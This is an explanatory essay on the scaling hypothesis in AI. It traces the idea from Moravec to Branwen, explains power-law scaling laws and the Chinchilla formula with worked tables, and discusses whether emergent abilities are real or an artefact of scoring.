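# The scaling hypothesis and what it explains about frontier AI labs

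## What the scaling hypothesis says

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general learning systems keep growing more intelligent, at least up to human level, as people give them more computing power, data and adjustable parameters. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. If the hypothesis is true, people can reach human-level AI mainly by building larger versions of existing systems; otherwise, they first need a new discovery. Commentators often use the hypothesis to explain how the frontier labs spend and plan. These are the companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

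The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, long before any computer could test it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) gave its best-known statement in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, citing GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just announced, as strong evidence.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a program built from many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

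*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes the loop that sets a network's parameters automatically. The network starts with random parameters and makes a prediction about an example from its training data, the text, images or other material it learns from. A formula turns the error into a single number, the loss, and lower is better. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the loop repeats. After training, engineers measure the loss on examples they kept out of the training data, since a network can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. The scaling hypothesis is concerned with the loss on these new examples.

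In supervised learning, people first label the examples, for instance by marking a picture as a dog. Language models can learn from ordinary writing without labels, because the right answer after "the cat jumped on the" is the next word in the text. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Labs then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is the use of the model after training.

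Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data, because every piece of data has to pass through the network. Branwen's figure for GPT-3 works out to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine doing a million billion operations a second about ten years. Inference also uses compute, and it uses more when a model reasons at length or when many copies run at once.

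### From raw power to the bitter lesson

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that his colleagues were overlooking processing power, an essential ingredient of intelligence. Intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, so he thought it was perhaps easier to produce than people assumed. But the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He compared the problem to flight, where an aircraft with too little power for its weight is very hard to design, but "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers can refine the wings later, once they have clumsy aeroplanes to experiment on.

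Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy (1976), disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". But McCarthy granted that the shortest path might well include the million-fold increase in processing power.

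The dispute was, and still is, about whether AI is short of computing power or ideas. The two shortages are hard to separate. Moravec (2004) later recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had imagined the growing computer as a platform on which to evolve the algorithms, so he expected more power to produce the ideas. By the late 1990s he thought the record supported him. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the performance of AI programs tended to improve at the same pace as researchers got access to faster hardware.

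*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), draws on two more decades of results. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with much less built-in knowledge replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

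According to Sutton, researchers each time built their own knowledge into the system, which helped at first and was satisfying. Then progress levelled off, and a rival method that could use more computation, through search or learning, overtook theirs. He blames the length of research projects. Over a few years the available computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems like the only way to improve the system. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes massively cheaper.

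The bitter lesson is about which kind of method performs best. A method could outperform all the others and still fall short of human level, so the lesson supports the scaling hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he had written down basically the same idea in 2017, under the name "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He holds that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as everything grows, and two factors related to numerical stability. Size alone is not enough on this view, and Amodei recalls that early language models generalised poorly until OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet.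 He now sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning that he saw in pretraining, with scores on many kinds of task rising steadily with the logarithm of training time. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was public.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, paraphrased his argument that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that models need far more examples than people do and called this a puzzle, but said it probably does not matter. He guesses that pretraining falls between what a person learns in a lifetime and what evolution put into the brain beforehand.

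Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2020) that the ideas behind deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had existed for years. The field first lacked data and compute, and then lacked conviction that combining them would work. His own conviction came partly from a calculation about the brain. Neurons are slow and fire perhaps ten times in a tenth of a second, yet a person can recognise an object in that time. He reasoned that a ten-layer network should be able to do the same if it was big enough and had enough labelled examples. He conceded that the doubters had been fairly rational, because at the time neural networks were the best method for almost nothing.

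GPT-3 convinced another doubter, Branwen, who had expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion parameters. They had not faded at GPT-3's 175 billion, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, had. More surprisingly, GPT-3 had a new kind of ability. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, though nobody had designed it to do so.

### The weak version and the strong version

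This led Branwen to what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. He compared this with biology, where human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate that claim from a weaker one. The weak version is only that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor. They consider this testable, since researchers can train models of different sizes and see whether the curve flattens. But they find it uninteresting on its own, because people care about the loss only because they expect models to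 gain abilities as it falls. The strong version is that ever more general abilities follow as the loss falls, up to human level and beyond. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it a little differently, as the claim that new abilities emerge *unexpectedly*, and they object that no test could refute a theory that never specifies the next ability in advance.

One can accept something like the weak version and reject the strong one. Sutskever had moved close to that position by late 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, to be followed by an age of research, and predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still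 be missing.

Branwen also uses the phrase "weak scaling hypothesis", but for a view he attributed to DeepMind in 2020 that isn't about loss curves. On that view, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time, and each module then scales once they have it. The view also holds that no special ingredient separates people from chimpanzees or rats, so a machine with the general intelligence of a rat would need only more of the same to match a person. Someone who accepts the weak hypothesis in Branwen's sense therefore expects human-level AI after a long period of invention, whereas someone who accepts only the weak version in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's sense is committed only to a claim about loss curves.

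### The argument in steps

Proponents tend to assert the conclusion and leave the steps unstated. A reconstruction of what they assume has two premises:

1. Bigger means smarter. General learning systems grow more intelligent as their compute, data and parameters grow, with no ceiling below human level. (This is the size premise.)
2. Intelligence depends on how a system processes information, and it makes no difference whether the system runs on neurons or on silicon. (This is substrate independence.)
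3. Therefore enough scale on computer chips yields human-level AI.

Substrate independence usually goes unstated, but Sutskever has come close to stating it outright. In a 2025 speech to graduates in Toronto, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he said "The brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital brain could not do the same things. In 2020 he had been more open that this was an assumption. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an artificial neuron was probably not that different from a real one if you squinted, so he had decided to assume this and proceed.

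Substrate independence supports the size premise, even though the conclusion follows from that premise alone if it already covers computers and rules out a ceiling. Nobody can observe the absence of a ceiling. Experiments cover only the sizes that people have built, and a trend that holds over all of them could still stop at the next. A ceiling below human level seems unlikely because human beings show that some physical system can reach that level, but they are evidence about chips only if chips can do what brains do, as substrate independence claims.

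If the size premise holds for the models built so far but substrate independence is false, machines may improve for years and then stall below human level, because some part of human intelligence depends on living tissue and no number of chips can supply it. The weak version of the hypothesis could still be true, with the loss continuing to fall as predicted.

Now suppose instead that substrate independence holds but the size premise fails. Some program running on some computer would then have human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to find that program, and building larger models would cost a lot without finding it. McCarthy held a similar but more confident view in 1976. He thought that computers were already good enough and that the necessary ideas were missing.

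Even if both premises are true, they don't establish how much scale is enough, when labs could reach it, or what it would cost. The argument would be equally sound if the required scale were ten times what labs use today or more than the world could ever build. Anyone planning around the hypothesis also has to estimate how much scale is needed and how fast it is coming.

### Why predicting text might take intelligence

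Getting from the weak version to the strong one requires an explanation of why a smaller error at predicting the next word should produce anything worth calling intelligence. The usual explanation is what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model must reduce its training data to regularities to predict text it has never seen, and the best summary of those regularities is a model of whatever produced the text, namely people and the world they write about. Sutskever holds this view and has argued that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality behind it.

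Branwen gives the fullest version of the hypothesis, which he calls the pretraining thesis, and follows a model through its training. He measures loss in bits per character. If the model gave probability *p* to the character that came next, the loss for that character is −log₂ *p*, and the loss for a whole text is the average over its characters. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to each of the 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is 8 bits. The right-hand column below converts each loss back into a typical probability for the correct character, which is 2 to the power of minus the loss.

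| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) | Typical chance given to the right character |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces come | about 5 | 1 in 32 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3–4 | 1 in 16 to 1 in 8 |
| Which words keep company ("Jefferson", "Washington") | just under 3 | slightly better than 1 in 8 |
| Word order, so that sentences start to make sense | about 2 | 1 in 4 |
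| Style and grammar that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 | 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 |
| (A person doing the same task) | about 0.7 | about 6 in 10 |

A language model's early gains are large and take little compute. The errors that remain are rare, and fixing each one barely lowers the average loss. For example, in a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model with no grasp of pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" at even odds. This adds one bit of loss, but the sentence is more than 70 characters long, so the average loss per character rises by less than 0.02 bits. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead over ten sentences lowers the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

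Branwen puts the remaining gap between the model and humans at predicting text at more than 0.4 bits, and attributes it to everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, where an essay is heading, and what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another. The model has already gained all it can from spelling and word frequencies, so only reasoning and knowledge of the world can reduce its loss further. A model that matched people at predicting every text could, by definition, do any job that consists of writing text, and Branwen asks on what grounds anyone would then deny that it understood.

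Size matters because memorising is easier than understanding. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so a small network with a small training set will memorise sums. A training set the size of the internet contains far too many sums to store this way, and at some point the most compact way to predict the data is to learn addition itself. Branwen thinks that the same pressure, applied across thousands of kinds of problem, produced GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt.

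Branwen says in a note that the bit counts are illustrative. They come from observations of small networks that predicted one character at a time, while GPT-3 predicts longer chunks of text. He raises more serious doubts about the thesis itself. He found it logically impeccable but did not believe it for years, because it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has plenty of methods that would produce intelligence in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. The subtle patterns might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists. Models might have to be absurdly larger, or their design might be wrong for abstraction, so that they would level off whatever anyone did. A model might also keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason.

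This last doubt remains however far the loss falls. Because the loss is an average, a model can reduce it by learning more surnames and dates as well as by learning to think, and we can't tell from the loss which has happened. Some of the remaining error is also due to chance, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character, and no amount of intelligence will remove it. The thesis is persuasive about a model that has reached the human score, but much less informative about one that is only halfway there.

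GPT-3's results changed Branwen's mind more than the reasoning did. The model worked despite crude training and a design he considered obsolete, and its loss matched the value extrapolated from the earlier curve. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that its new abilities would appear at that size. When asked what a larger model would learn, he said he did not know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. He was more willing to estimate how much compute a model would need to match human performance. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, extended the curve in a way he called irresponsible, and arrived at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and perhaps $1 billion by 2038 if the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months.

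## How loss falls as models grow

The weak version of the hypothesis is only about the curve that Branwen extended. Researchers have measured this curve over many orders of magnitude, and labs use it to plan their training runs.

### What a power law is

A power law for loss has the form L = k / x^a, where L is the loss, x is whatever the researchers increase (parameters, data or compute), and k and a are constants fitted to their results. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying x by ten divides L by 10^a, whatever the starting value of x. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in x reduces the loss by about 11%.

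Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − a log x, a straight line with slope −a. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Anyone can extend that line with a ruler. On ordinary axes, the same curve falls steeply and then seems to go flat.

Small differences in the exponent a greatly change how much x must grow to halve the loss. The required factor is 2^(1/a), which is 4 if a is 0.5 and just over a million if a is 0.05.

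### Measuring the curve

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on small slices of a large dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, and searched for the best network size for each slice. This took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In every field the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents from about 0.07 for language to 0.35 for images. Doubling the data therefore cut an image classifier's loss by about a fifth, but a word-predicting model's by less than 5%. Most theories had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so real networks improved much more slowly with added data than expected.

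Better designs lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-predicting network had nearly identical exponents. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, lowered the loss of character-predicting networks by about 5% at every dataset size but barely changed the slope.

The power law held only for intermediate amounts of data. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, image classifiers did little better than guessing. With large amounts, a network stopped improving once it had more data than it could learn from. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

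*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, concentrated on language and covered a far wider range. The team trained transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A token is the chunk of text that a model reads or predicts in one step, and in their data it averaged about 0.7 of a word.

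"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Each exponent held only when nothing else was the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The paper reported no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

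A lab with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Labs roughly followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was 60% larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

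In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2.

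Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it on a schedule during a run, and the loss reaches its lowest value only near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and took their results for shorter training from partway through it, which made short runs look worse than they were. They had also not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a very small model, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

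Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a varied collection of texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data may have included more of the test passages. The team therefore put less weight on the comparison of losses.

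The ratio of 20 to 1 is best only for a lab that wants the lowest loss from a given training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so labs have deliberately trained them far past that ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Using a smaller model requires little extra training compute at first. By Chinchilla's formula, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 20% more.

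### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. Its published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, seen once each. These last two terms make up the reducible loss.

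This table gives the formula's predictions for Gopher, Chinchilla, and two imaginary models with ten and a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
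| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.75 |

Gopher's shortage of data added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text, which raised the size term of the loss by 0.03 and lowered the data term by 0.09.

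Increasing Chinchilla's parameters and data tenfold each takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. These losses use natural logarithms and are measured per token, unlike Branwen's bits per character. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 6. The total loss falls by only 6%, but this removes half of the reducible loss, the only part that any model could remove. On Branwen's account, reasoning matters most for removing the last of it.

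The fixed floor also explains why the exponents here are much larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a power law to the total loss. Over the same hundredfold increase, their law would predict a fall of about 21%. Both teams fitted their laws to real results, but the predictions diverge quickly beyond the range of the data.

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding was one cause. Shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which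 contradicted the 20 that the same team had found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla. The refit restores the 20:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the loss in the example goes from 1.97 to 1.89, and the reducible part falls by a little more than half. The practical advice still holds, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it also holds when the models' parameter counts are off by up to 15%. Long-range predictions are less reliable. The refit raises the floor from 1.69 to about 1.82, so no amount of scaling would reach the 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model. The floor can only be estimated from the fit, and its standard error of 0.03 is more than two-fifths of the larger model's remaining reducible loss.

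### Altman's logarithm

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this account, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

The worked example fits this logarithmic relationship if we measure intelligence by the number of times the reducible loss halves. A hundredfold increase in compute halves it once, a ten-thousandfold increase twice, and a millionfold increase three times. If we use the loss itself, the returns are worse than logarithmic, because successive hundredfold increases lower it by 0.12, then 0.06, then 0.03. We can't determine from the scaling law which measure of intelligence is right. Altman also includes inference compute, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

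Replying to Altman in *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) points out that Altman's word "log" implies diminishing returns, so more resources always give better results, but each further unit adds less than the one before. He adds that scaling laws are generalisations from experiments and may break down. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a similar point about a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. The model's score on a mathematics contest rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

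MacKenzie is right about the arithmetic, and Altman concedes it. They disagree about how much an extra step of intelligence is worth. Altman holds that the social and economic value of equal steps grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives no evidence for this in the essay, and no scaling law could provide it. He also says that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which partly offsets the logarithmic returns when they are measured in dollars. MacKenzie suggests that companies may also keep spending because they expect the winner to take the whole market, which would make even a slightly better model worth a lot, or because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to human-level AI.

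### What has to work for the curve to appear

Making a small network bigger is easy, but for decades the results were usually disappointing. Loss falls smoothly with size only when the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure all work at once.

For loss to keep falling as models grow, the objective has to keep rewarding improvement. Next-token prediction does this, because a model can lower its loss only by giving better probabilities to real text, and there is always more to get right. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs may need just a few visual cues, and making it larger won't help once it has learned them.

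The data must contain patterns of every degree of rarity, so that a larger model can always learn some that a smaller one can't. If the patterns are too simple, even a small model will learn them all, and if the data are mostly noise, the loss will stop falling while it is still high. People must also care about the patterns. A model trained on unfiltered web pages learns the habits of online forums long before it learns any research mathematics.

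The architecture has to be able to represent those patterns, and signals have to pass through all its layers without exploding or fading away. Very deep networks were hard to train until designers added shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it to the next one. The optimiser then has to find good values for billions of parameters. The simplest method, which adjusts them all at the same rate, works badly for large language models, while a method called Adam adapts the rate for each parameter separately. The optimiser's settings matter too. When Hoffmann and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule meant for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one, the loss was noticeably higher.

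Lastly, a large run needs thousands of chips working in sync and software without subtle bugs. Suppose a bug leaks a little information about the next token into the model's input. A small model may be unable to use this information, so nobody notices the bug, but a large model learns to rely on it and predicts much worse without it.

These conditions complicate Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's test for the weak version. The curve may flatten because scaling has reached a limit or because the engineers have made a mistake. Hestness and colleagues found that their language models departed from the trend line on larger subsets of the data. They took this as a sign of poor settings, and changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step closed much of the gap. An unexplained flattening would count against the weak version only after competent teams had tried and failed to fix it.

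### Where the exponents come from

These conditions help to explain why the loss keeps falling, but not why it falls at one particular rate. A recent theory derives the rate from the text itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the idea that a model can use an earlier word only if its training data reveal a connection between that word and the next one. The argument then takes three steps:

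1. Connections weaken with distance. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β, where β is a constant that researchers can measure in the text.
2. A dataset of P tokens also contains accidental correlations, of a size around 1/√P, and these drown out any real one that is weaker. Setting n^−β equal to 1/√P gives the longest distance over which the model can learn a connection, which is P^(1/2β). If β were 1, a hundred times as much data would let it look ten times further back.
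3. Seeing further back makes the next token less uncertain. The uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ, where γ is a second measurable constant. Putting the distance from step 2 into this expression shows that the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both constants in two datasets, one of simple children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. When they trained transformers on each, the loss fell at very nearly the predicted rate. This is strong evidence for the theory because they did not adjust any constant to make the curves agree. But the theory covers only the case where the amount of data is what limits performance, and both datasets are tiny compared with what a frontier lab uses.

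Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents depend little on the text. They attribute them to features that current language models share, especially softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. By their account, the data and parameter exponents are both about one third, close to the Chinchilla values. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.46, compared with 0.50 in the worked example using the original constants and 0.44 using the refit.

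If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, text with different statistics could give a steeper curve. Liu and Gore's account implies instead that better data and designs of the present kind will lower the curve without changing its slope, as Hestness and colleagues found for designs in 2017. Liu and Gore also infer that the number of training steps may limit pretraining more than the supply of new text does, in which case labs could gain by reusing text. They present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and the Chinchilla results are too scattered to rule out exponents somewhat different from one third.

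### Predicting a large run from small ones

Labs can use scaling laws without knowing where the exponents come from. A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the design beforehand. In one of their methods for doing this, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little data. The team plotted the best size for each budget on logarithmic axes, drew a straight line through the nine points, and extended it to Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times the largest in the experiment. Chinchilla's success showed that the line still predicted a good model size at that budget.

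The same approach helps a lab choose between designs. If two designs have curves with the same slope, the one that does better in small experiments should stay ahead at full size. This prediction can fail if the experiments are too small to reach the power-law region, or if a design has problems that appear only at scale. Even the Chinchilla line was not perfectly straight. Fitting it to only the smallest runs gave different predictions from fitting it to only the largest, and the team had just two comparable full-size models to check it against.

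A fitted law applies to one family of models, trained in one way on one body of text. Even a change in how the lab divides text into tokens changes the law's constants, so a loss of 1.81 at one company isn't comparable to a loss of 1.81 at another. The Chinchilla formula has no term for data quality or reinforcement learning, and it doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. It also gives a loss for any amount of data and compute, whether or not anyone could obtain them. The last model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens and ten thousand times Chinchilla's compute.

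## Does lower loss mean more intelligence?

The Chinchilla formula predicts a model's loss, not what the model can do, so the formula could be exactly right and the strong version still false. Researchers have given models of different sizes the same tests to see whether scores rise as loss falls. Many scores stayed at the level of guessing across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply.

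### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of short sums, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. The scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose sharply on the same test only at 68 billion. On the exam questions of MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

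Some techniques also work only in large models, though the threshold is not fixed. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Google researchers found that training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but another team soon got this training to work in smaller models of a different design.

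One of the cases shows the risk of giving up on scale too early. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the cause was its design, in which the model processes text in only one direction. PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance.

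*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of the jumps to the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

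Such a rule can create a jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the loss per digit halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The chance of getting one digit right is e^−loss. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is the tenth power of that.

| Relative model size | Loss per digit | Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
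|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss follows a perfect power law, and the number of wrong digits falls steadily as the models get larger. But on a test of a hundred sums, each marked right or wrong, the two smallest models will probably score zero. The ability then seems to appear suddenly at the third or fourth size.

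Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but set many more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

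This explains many of the published jumps, but the jumps can still matter. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so for the accountant the ability does arrive suddenly. The smooth curve underneath doesn't show when that will happen either. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six of their tasks was already improving in models whose scores were stuck at chance, but they still couldn't use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

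Later experiments found jumps in performance that remain however the task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has at least a certain number of layers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed sudden jumps in ability during training. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that started from different random parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller copies never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Copies of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models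 learned it earlier on average. The probability a copy gave to the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved version and the next. Probability is a gradual measure of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, so the scoring can't have caused this jump.

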